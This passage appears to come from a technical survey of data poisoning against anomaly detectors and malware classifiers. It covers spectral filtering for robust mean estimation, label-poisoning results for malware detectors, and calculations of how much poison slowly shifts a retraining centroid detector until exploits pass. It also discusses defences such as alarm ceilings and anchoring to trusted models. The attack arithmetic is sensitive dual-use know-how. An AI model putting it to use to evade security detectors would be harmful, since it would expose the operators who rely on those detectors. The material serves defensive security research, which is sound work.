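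Koh and colleagues did not test micro-model voting, the method of Cretu and colleagues. They treat it separately because it uses each item's arrival time, which the five filters ignore. The vote would remove a burst of identical packets that would get past a nearest-neighbor filter. To defeat both, the attacker has to spread the copies over most of the slices.

### How a shifted mean increases the variance

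Koh and colleagues doubt that a better outlier detector would solve the problem. Even if each poison point looks plausible by itself, many together can distort an average. Methods from high-dimensional robust statistics avoid this difficulty by testing for the poison's combined effect. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains the central idea.

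Suppose the clean data has a variance of 1 in every direction. An attacker supplies a share ε of the points and places them all at distance m from the true mean, in the same direction. Then

shift of the mean = εm

added variance in that direction ≈ εm².

The attacker can't move the mean far without noticeably raising the variance. With ε = 0.01 and m = 10, the mean shifts by 0.1 and the variance roughly doubles, from 1 to 2. With m = 2, the variance increases only to about 1.04, which could easily be due to chance, but the mean shifts by only 0.02.

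More generally, poison that shifts the mean by s adds about s²/ε to the variance. If the variance exceeds 1 by no more than λ, the shift is at most about √(ελ), which is 0.03 for ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.1.

The defender doesn't know which direction the attacker chose, but doesn't have to try them all. The largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is the largest variance in any direction, and its eigenvector gives that direction. Both are quick to compute.

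A filter that uses only distance from the mean can miss this poison entirely. If there are 100 independent variables, each with a variance of 1, a typical clean reading is about √100 = 10 away from the mean, because small deviations in many variables add up. Poison at m = 10 is therefore no farther out than ordinary readings. A filter can still detect it because the poison all lies in one direction, while clean readings are spread across many. An attacker could make the poison look like clean data by scattering it in random directions, but its effects on the mean would then largely cancel out. Diakonikolas and Kane conclude that a filter needs to remove only the outliers that can noticeably change the estimate.

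### Why separate medians are not enough

The simpler method of taking the median of each variable separately also lets small errors in many variables add up, even though the median has a breakdown point of 50%. Suppose 1% of the readings are poison and each poisoned reading is one standard deviation too high in all 100 variables, which puts it at distance 10. The mean then shifts by 0.01 in each variable, or 0.1 overall. If the clean data is Gaussian, each median shifts by about 0.013, or 0.13 overall, which is slightly worse than the mean.

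With 10,000 variables, the same share of poison can shift the medians by about 1.3 overall. In general, their error can grow in proportion to ε√d, where d is the number of variables. The error of the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all readings, can grow the same way. The Tukey median, another generalization of the median, avoids this growth by considering every direction at once, but nobody knows an efficient way to compute it in the general case.

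### The filtering loop and its guarantee

A spectral filter uses the largest eigenvalue to decide when to remove points and the eigenvector to decide which ones. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, published in 2016, gives a version for Gaussian data with a known variance of 1 in every direction:

1. Calculate the mean and the covariance matrix of the remaining points.
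2. Find the direction in which the variance differs most from 1.
3. If the difference is at most a constant times ε·log(1/ε), stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the mean along that direction. Remove the points beyond a cutoff where there are many more than clean data would produce, then return to step 1.

In the example with m = 10, the poison makes up 1% of the points and lies ten standard deviations out along the direction the filter finds. Clean Gaussian data has practically no points beyond five standard deviations, so a cutoff there removes all the poison and almost nothing else.

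When the poison lies closer to the clean data, the filter also removes clean points. The proof still holds as long as at least two thirds of the points removed in each round are poison, because the data then gets cleaner every round. If the defender knows only a bound on the variance of the clean data and not the shape of its tails, a randomized version can remove each point with a probability that increases with its squared distance along the suspicious direction.

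The table gives the guaranteed limits on the error of the mean without constant factors, and the required number of readings without constant or logarithmic factors.

| Assumption about the clean data | Limit on the error | ε = 1% | ε = 10% | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance 1 in every direction, tails no heavier than Gaussian | ε·√log(1/ε) | 0.021 | 0.15 | d/ε² |
| Variance at most σ² in every direction | σ·√ε | 0.10σ | 0.32σ | d/ε |

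Neither limit grows with the number of variables, and under the stated assumptions no method can improve on them by more than a constant factor. The guarantee covers every attack within the share ε, even if the attacker knows the filter. It also holds if the attacker can inspect the clean data and replace some of it, which an outsider who can only send packets to a server cannot do. Koh and colleagues call this kind of proof, under a clearly defined threat model, the gold standard.

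The proofs assume that the clean readings are independent draws from one distribution and that the defender knows an upper limit on ε. This limit must be below one half, and several proofs require it to be below an unspecified constant. In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) concede that the original algorithm tolerated only a very small share of bad points. In many realistic cases, a straightforward implementation removed no outliers.

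The researchers therefore adjusted the cutoffs to the data. In simulations with up to hundreds of variables, the improved filter's error was barely larger than the error from random sampling alone, while the errors of older methods grew with the number of variables. The bad points came from distributions the researchers had chosen in advance. The simulations are good evidence that the filter removes that kind of contamination, but the claim about all possible attacks rests on the proofs.

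### Limits for anomaly detectors

The guarantee is for the mean, but an anomaly detector also needs an estimate of how much normal data varies. The basic filter must be given the clean variance or a limit on it. An operator with unchecked data usually doesn't know either, and can't tell whether a variance of 2 comes from poison or from the plant's normal behavior. For example, a maintenance mode that takes up 1% of the time and lies ten standard deviations from normal operation increases the variance exactly as the poison did, and the filter removes the maintenance data too.

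A filter by Diakonikolas and colleagues also estimates the covariance matrix, but it requires the clean data to be Gaussian and needs about d²/ε² readings. For the 44 variables of the water treatment data and ε = 1%, this means 19 million readings before constant and logarithmic factors, or more than seven months of data at one reading per second. Successive readings from a plant also resemble each other, so they aren't the independent draws that the proofs assume.

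A guarantee that the mean is correct also doesn't protect a detector that learns something else from the data. Suppose an attacker hides six copies of one reading, at distance 10 from the mean, among 10,000 readings of 44 variables. The copies shift the mean by 0.006 and add 0.06 to the variance in their direction. In clean Gaussian data of that size with unit variance, chance alone raises the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix to about 1.14, so a spectral filter would leave the copies in place. They do no harm to the mean, but a nearest-neighbor detector trained on this data would treat the attack as normal.

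### Poisoned labels in malware detection

A recent attack on malware detectors uses small groups of poisoned files in a similar way. Developers often train these detectors on labels from antivirus programs. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed a few bytes in each file in a set so that antivirus programs mislabeled it, while barely changing the features that a detector learns from. A detector trained on these files and labels then misclassified the original files.

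The researchers chose 60 target files, half malware and half harmless, and added up to 100 poisoned versions of each to the training data. At 100 versions per target, the poison for one target made up 0.06% of the data and the poison for all targets made up 3.7%. They tested eight detectors with labels from Microsoft Defender alone and with the combined labels of 13 antivirus programs. Of the six defenses, five were filters that removed the most suspicious 5% of each class, and the sixth was an ensemble trained on five separate parts of the data. The table shows the average percentage of targets that the detectors misclassified.

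| Defense | Labels from 13 programs | Labels from Microsoft Defender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.08 | 97.92 |
| Spectral filter | 86.67 | 93.13 |
| Distance and slab filter | 86.19 | 90.42 |
| Loss filter | 82.14 | 88.54 |
| Beatrix | 83.10 | 88.75 |
| SCAn | 84.29 | 92.50 |
| Five-part ensemble | 86.38 | 88.88 |

(Beatrix and SCAn are filters from research on hidden triggers in models. The averages are the printed ones. Recalculating them from the results for each detector changes those for the defenses by up to two percentage points.)

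The best defense lowered the attack's success by about ten percentage points. Yang and colleagues explain that the filters look for poison that stands out, but the poisoned files stay close to normal ones in the features the detectors use. The spectral filter may also have done poorly because the poison for one target is only about 0.1% of its class. By the shift-and-variance formula, even poison ten standard deviations out would raise the variance by only about 10%, and the poison for different targets probably lies in different directions.

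The ensemble's failure is also unsurprising. Splitting the data among five models guarantees the vote against at most two poisoned files, even when all five agree. The attacker used 100 per target, or about 20 per part.

These results come from a setting very different from unlabeled anomaly detection. The attack attaches false labels to files that otherwise look ordinary, whereas an unlabeled detector trains without labels. The six defenses performed poorly against this particular attack even though the attacker didn't design the poison to get past them, and an attacker who targeted them might do better still. The small amount of poison needed per target is more relevant to anomaly detectors. An attacker who wants a model to accept one particular file needs far less poison than someone trying to raise its overall error rate, and a filter based on large effects on the whole dataset can easily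 miss it.

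## Slow poisoning of a detector that keeps retraining

A robust estimator limits how far poison can shift a detector in one training run. But if the detector keeps retraining on data it has accepted, an attacker can shift it slightly, wait for the update, and shift it again. For one simple detector, defined by a center and a radius, researchers have worked out that how far an attacker can shift it depends mainly on the attacker's share of the new data and much less on how long the attack lasts.

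### A center, a fixed radius and an update rule

The centroid detector uses the mean of its n training points as the center c and flags a new point x if

‖x − c‖ > r

where ‖x − c‖ is the distance from the center and r is the radius of the accepted region. The online version updates the center after every point it accepts and ignores the points it flags. The radius stays fixed. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, explain that operators usually set it by hand after looking at the alarms, and that a radius learned from the data would be one more thing to poison.

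Payl and Anagram have been described as centroid detectors with their own distance functions, but this description fits Payl much better than Anagram. The limits below depend on averaging, so they don't protect a detector that can learn to accept an attack from one packet.

The attacker wants the detector to accept a point A that lies outside the accepted region. Sending A itself achieves nothing, because the detector flags and ignores it. The attacker instead sends points that the detector accepts but that pull the center toward A. Displacement measures the progress of this attack:

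D = (cᵢ − c₀) · a / r

Here c₀ is the original center, cᵢ is the center after i new points, and a is the unit vector pointing from c₀ to A. If A lies 1.18 radii from the original center, the attack succeeds at D = 0.18. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and the current center, and can add data but not change existing data.

### If the attacker supplies all the new data

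The attacker's best move is to place each point at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of A. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, credit Nelson (2005) and Nelson and Joseph (2006) with the first analysis of this attack. They studied a detector that never discards old data. The k-th poison point then has a weight of 1/(n + k) and moves the center by that fraction of a radius, so after i points

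D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

Solving for i gives i ≥ n·(e^D − 1). With n = 1,000 original points, the attacker needs about 6,390 points to reach D = 2 and about 147,000 to reach D = 5.

Retraining less often makes the attack even harder. All the poison in one batch has to fit inside the same accepted region, so a single retraining moves the center by less than one radius. By the same calculation, reaching D = 2 takes about 26,000 poison points over three retrainings and about 8,300 over ten.

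But a detector that keeps everything also adapts more and more slowly to legitimate change, which defeats the purpose of updating it. Kloft and Laskov therefore analyzed detectors that hold the number of points at n. In the simplest version, each new point replaces a point at the current mean:

cᵢ₊₁ = cᵢ + (x − cᵢ)/n

A poison point at the edge is one radius from the center, so it moves the center by 1/n of a radius every time, and

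D = i/n.

Reaching D = 2 now takes 2,000 points instead of 6,390. Removing a random old point gives the same result on average.

Removing the oldest point, as a sliding time window does, helps the attacker even more. The first points to leave are honest ones near the original center, so each replacement moves the center by about (1 + D)/n rather than 1/n, and the attacker reaches D = 2 after roughly 1,160 points. Kloft and Laskov, however, treat this rule as similar to the simplest one.

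In simulations with n = 100, displacement grew linearly even when the detector removed the old point most similar to the new one, a rule that might be expected to slow the attack because it keeps the window varied. Displacement grew faster in data with more variables, and with 100 variables this rule was less secure than the simplest one.

### If honest data keeps arriving

An attacker on a public server rarely controls all the new data. Suppose each new point is poison with probability ε and honest otherwise, and the honest points average out at the original center. A poison point moves the center forward by 1/n of a radius, while an honest one pulls it back by D/n on average. The expected change per point is

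(ε − (1 − ε)·D) / n.

The pull of the honest points grows with the displacement until the two forces balance, so the expected displacement never exceeds

ε / (1 − ε),

however long the attack lasts. This limit is simply the number of poison points per honest point. At ε = 0.05 there are 5 poison points for every 95 honest ones, and the center moves by at most about 0.053 radii on average. To reach D = 0.5, the attacker has to supply a third of the data.

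| Displacement needed | Poison points, all data kept | Poison points, fixed n | Share needed if honest data arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 | 649 | 500 | 33.3% |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 | 66.7% |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 | 83.3% |

(The two middle columns assume n = 1,000 and an attacker who supplies all the new data.)

Keeping all the old data makes a big difference only for distant targets. At D = 0.18, the attacker needs 17 extra points. Keeping the data delays the center's approach to the limit ε/(1 − ε) but doesn't change the limit, because the honest points pull the center back in the same way. With a fixed n and ε = 0.05, the expected displacement reaches 61% of the limit after n new points and 94% after 3n.

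Spreading poison thinly works badly against a centroid detector that keeps retraining, but very well against micro-model voting. Five or six packets a day are enough to keep an attack in the rolling vote on www1. That server receives about 186,000 packets a day, so the same poison would move the centroid detector's center by no more than about 0.00003 radii. A burst is more dangerous. With n = 1,000, 180 poison points in a row move the center by 0.18 radii. Normal traffic then pulls it back, leaving about 37% of the displacement after another 1,000 points, so the attacker has to attack soon after the burst.

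The limit applies to the average over many possible runs, and an individual run can exceed it. For a long attack with ε = 0.05, Kloft and Laskov's variance formula gives a standard deviation below about 0.024 radii at n = 1,000 and below 0.0024 at n = 100,000. The first figure is nearly half the limit, and an attacker needs to get lucky only once. Their simulation used n = 100,000 and followed the predicted curve closely.

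### Adding a ceiling on false alarms

This calculation assumes that the detector accepts every honest point. But as the center moves, honest points on the far side may fall outside the accepted region. The detector then rejects the points that would have pulled the center back most strongly, so the attacker makes faster progress.

Kloft and Laskov therefore add a ceiling α on the share of honest points that the detector may reject. If the share exceeds α, the defender assumes an attack and reloads the original center. The expected displacement is then at most

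(ε + α·(1 − ε)) / ((1 − ε)·(1 − α)).

With ε = 0.05, a ceiling of 0.5% gives a limit of 0.058 radii, slightly above the 0.053 that applies when the detector never rejects an honest point. A ceiling of 5% would nearly double the limit to 0.108. The proof also requires the honest data to be symmetric around its mean in the direction of the attack, because otherwise a reload could itself help the attacker.

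The ceiling is hard to apply because the defender has to know which alarms are false. In their experiments, Kloft and Laskov measured the false alarm rate on 500 requests they knew to be harmless, so a ceiling of 0.5% meant between two and three false alarms. For live systems, they suggest collecting new data for a day or so, estimating the rate, and only then updating the center.

If the defender instead counts all alarms in live traffic, anyone can trigger a reload by sending strange but harmless requests. If the alarm ceiling is 0.5%, such requests need to make up only about 0.5% of the traffic. This wouldn't get an attack accepted, but it would stop the detector from adapting to legitimate changes.

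### Twenty exploits against a web server

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on web requests recorded over ten days at the Fraunhofer Institute FIRST. They drew 2,950 harmless requests at random from about 145,000. The attacks were 69 instances of 20 exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing network security. The detector compared requests by their 3-grams and separated attacks from harmless requests well when trained on clean data.

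In the first experiment the attacker supplied all the new data. The detector started with 250 requests and at each update removed the old request most similar to the new one, which is the hardest removal rule to attack. All 20 exploits eventually got through. The attacker had to overwrite between 2% and 35% of the initial requests, or at most about 88. The center moved about half as fast as D = i/n predicts, probably because the attacker had to build real requests and could only approximate the best poison.

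For the case with honest traffic, Kloft and Laskov measured how far each exploit lay outside the accepted region of a detector trained on 1,000 requests. They then used ε = D/(1 + D) to calculate the share of traffic an attacker would need. The table shows five of the 20 exploits, including the nearest and the farthest.

| Exploit | Distance from the boundary, in radii | Traffic share needed |
|---|---|---|
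| ALT-N WebAdmin overflow | 0.058 | 5.5% |
| AWStats | 0.067 | 6.3% |
| PHP Include | 0.097 | 8.8% |
| HTTP tunnel | 0.160 | 13.8% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179 | 15.2% |

Fifteen of the 20 exploits required more than 13% of the traffic. (Kloft and Laskov summarize the range as 5% to 20%, but the highest value they list is 15.2%.) All the exploits were less than a fifth of a radius outside the region, so the large benefit of keeping all the old data would have made little difference here.

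Simulated attacks closely matched these figures. The WebDAV exploit succeeded when the attacker supplied 16% of the traffic and failed at 14%. The WebAdmin exploit succeeded at 6% and failed at 4.5%. But the simulation also satisfied the theory's assumptions. It drew honest requests at random from a fixed set of 500, so normal traffic couldn't change and the attacker's share was the same at all hours.

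Kloft and Laskov argue that supplying 5% or more of the traffic would be extremely expensive on a highly visible site. Whether this is true also depends on n. On a server as busy as www1, an attacker who supplies 6% of the traffic would reach a displacement of 0.058 at n = 1,000 after about 2,550 new packets, of which only about 150 would be poison. This would take less than 20 minutes. At n = 1,000,000, the attacker would need about 150,000 poison packets over nearly 13 days. A larger n doesn't change the required share, but it forces the attacker to maintain that share for much longer.

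The share of poison also has to stay low at all times, not just on average. Suppose a server receives 95 honest packets a minute by day and an attacker adds 5. If honest traffic drops by 90% at night and the attacker keeps the same rate, 5 poison packets arrive for every 9.5 honest ones. The limit rises from 0.053 to 0.53 radii, and with n = 1,000 the center would move 0.18 radii within about 45 minutes. A defender could reduce this risk by setting n to cover several days, or by giving each hour's data a fixed total weight, although the second option makes each packet at night more influential.

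### A contaminated start and several kinds of normal

Kloft and Laskov's theory assumes that the starting center comes from purely harmless data, which most operators lack. If poison has moved the center before the updates begin, harmless points will gradually pull it back, provided the detector accepts them. The updates don't correct the radius, however, because it is fixed.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 training points are attacks lying three times as far from the center as the edge of the normal data. They shift the center by only about 3% of the correct radius. But an operator who sets the radius to include 99.9% of the training points will choose one about three times the correct size, because only one point may remain outside. The detector then accepts the attacks from the first day, and no later update makes the region smaller. The operator has to clean the data, or use a robust estimate of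 the spread, before choosing the radius.

A single center also describes many systems poorly, and a low limit in radii offers little protection if the radius is much larger than the normal variation. For the pump with separate day and night flows, the mean is 34 liters per second, and the radius has to be about 27 to include the night readings. A displacement of 0.053 radii is then 1.4 liters per second, which is more than the standard deviation of 1 in either period. With a separate detector for each period and a radius of 3, the same displacement would be only 0.16 liters per second.

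Kloft and Laskov show that their results also hold for centroid detectors with kernels. Such detectors may solve the problem with the pump, but the limit then applies to distances in the transformed data, which an operator can't easily translate into liters per second.

### When normal behavior changes

The limit ε/(1 − ε) is how far poison can push the center from the honest mean. If concept drift moves the honest mean toward an attack, the attacker has less distance to cover. In the web experiment, the WebDAV exploit was 0.179 radii outside the region. If legitimate traffic had shifted 0.15 radii toward the exploit and the center had followed, the attacker would have needed to supply about 2.8% of the traffic instead of 15.2%.

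A sudden change in legitimate traffic causes a worse failure. If a redesigned website moves most legitimate requests outside the accepted region, the detector flags them and does not retrain on them. An attacker who keeps sending points inside the old region then supplies nearly all the data that the detector accepts. The limit on displacement no longer applies, and displacement grows almost as quickly as D = i/n.

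Such a change would push the false alarm rate above the ceiling, and the defender would then reload the original center. That center also rejects the new requests, so the rate would immediately exceed the ceiling again. In an earlier version of the work, Kloft and Laskov (2010) also switch off updates for a while after each reload, which stops the poisoning but leaves the detector with an outdated model. To replace it, the operator has to train a new model on recent data, which nobody has checked.

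Some systems change predictably enough for an attacker to plan around the changes. *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026) considers greenhouses where an anomaly detector retrains on a rolling window to keep up with plant growth and the seasons. An attacker could add small anomalies that drift slowly in one direction until the detector accepts clearly abnormal conditions, such as a sudden rise in humidity. The paper describes this threat but reports no experiment. Its detector is an autoencoder, which has no center or radius, so the limits for the centroid detector don't cover it. Those limits also don't cover the neural detectors for industrial systems studied by Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, whose work Ozbek and colleagues cite as the main research on poisoning during online training in that field.

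Drift alarms seem to help little in finding the poison. *Online AutoML* (2026) poisoned classifiers that learn continuously from labeled network data and checked whether a common drift detector raised its alarms at poisoned samples. When the attacker flipped labels, none of the alarms coincided with poison. When the attacker added noise to 40% of the samples, one of 24 alarms coincided with poison for an ordinary model, and one of two for a model trained to resist attacks. This test may slightly understate the alarms' value, because an alarm can come after the poisoned sample that triggered it. In malware detection, where drift detectors select samples for retraining, *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) treats the drift detector as a second target, because a successful attack has to get past both it and the classifier.

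Updating can also weaken a detector that nobody is attacking. *METANOIA* (2025) describes a system that detects intrusions in computer logs and uses incremental learning to follow concept drift. It warns that simply adding incremental learning to existing detectors makes them worse at finding intrusions.

### Robust estimates from a stream

The centroid detector already has a simple form of robustness because it ignores any point outside the accepted region, but that region grows with the number of variables. For Gaussian data with a standard deviation of 1 in every variable, a radius that includes 99.9% of readings is about 3.3 for one variable and 8.9 for the 44 variables of the water treatment data. At ε = 0.05, the limit of 0.053 radii is therefore 0.17 standard deviations for one variable and 0.47 for 44. The guaranteed error bound for spectral filters doesn't grow this way, so a defender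 could use such a filter to recalculate the center of each window. It is hard to predict how much this would help in practice because the bound contains unknown constants.

*Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) applies a robust mean to a stream of single-variable readings. It splits each sample in two, uses one half to choose an interval that excludes extreme values, and averages the readings from the other half that fall inside it. The estimate's error has one part that shrinks as the sample grows and another that depends on the share of contaminated readings. Once the second part dominates, a longer window no longer improves the estimate. A real change smaller than this remaining error would be hard to distinguish from poison.

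No estimator can remove the remaining error without further assumptions about the bad points. *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (2025) explains that if the bad points can follow any distribution, no estimator converges to the true mean, however much data arrives. Convergence becomes possible if the bad points have a known structure. In the model the paper studies, each bad point comes from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the honest data but a different mean. Measurement errors might fit this model, but an attacker has no reason to choose points that do.

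Some recent algorithms with similar names address a different problem. *Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (2026) covers methods that must summarize a stream in little memory and stay accurate even if someone chooses each new item after seeing the earlier results. These methods don't replace cleaning, because an accurate summary of a poisoned stream still includes the poisoned data.

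### Anchoring the detector to an older model

A defender can also compare the updated detector with an older model trained on checked data, and reject updates that move too far from it. Reloading the original center is a crude version of this. A more flexible version would let the center move freely within a maximum distance of the trusted one. There seems to be no published test of this for centroid detectors, but one can calculate what it would involve.

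In the web experiment, the closest exploit was 0.058 radii outside the accepted region. If the defender keeps the center within 0.05 radii of the trusted one, none of the 20 exploits is accepted, even when the attacker supplies all the new data for a whole night. An anchor like this therefore complements legitimate traffic, which limits thinly spread poison but can't stop a large burst. However, the anchor also prevents the center from following a legitimate change of more than 0.05 radii. The defender also has to know roughly how close attacks can be to normal data, and an unknown exploit may lie closer than any of the 20.

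The defender could let the anchor follow slow changes by replacing it with the current center once a month. An attacker who can dominate the traffic for a few hours before each replacement gains up to 0.05 radii a month and would reach the WebDAV exploit in the fourth month. An attacker limited to 5% of the traffic gains almost nothing from the replacements, because honest points still pull the center toward their mean.

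The rolling vote eventually replaces every micro-model, so it keeps no fixed reference. Kloft and Laskov point out that an attacker who knows the micro-models can send points that all of them accept and so poison the next one. If the current detector also accepts these points, the attack raises no alarms. A site could permanently keep some micro-models from a checked period in the vote. With 25 micro-models and V = 0.35, nine permanent ones would be enough to remove anything they all flag, because the score would be at least 9/25 = 0.36. But if all nine flagged requests from a new search form, they would keep removing those requests even after months of legitimate use.

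The defender could use a record of changes to the website to decide when to replace the anchor. If the record shows a new search form, the defender can test the form, collect sample requests from trusted users, and retrain the anchor on those requests. If the record shows no change but the center has reached its maximum distance from the anchor, the defender has reason to investigate before accepting more data.
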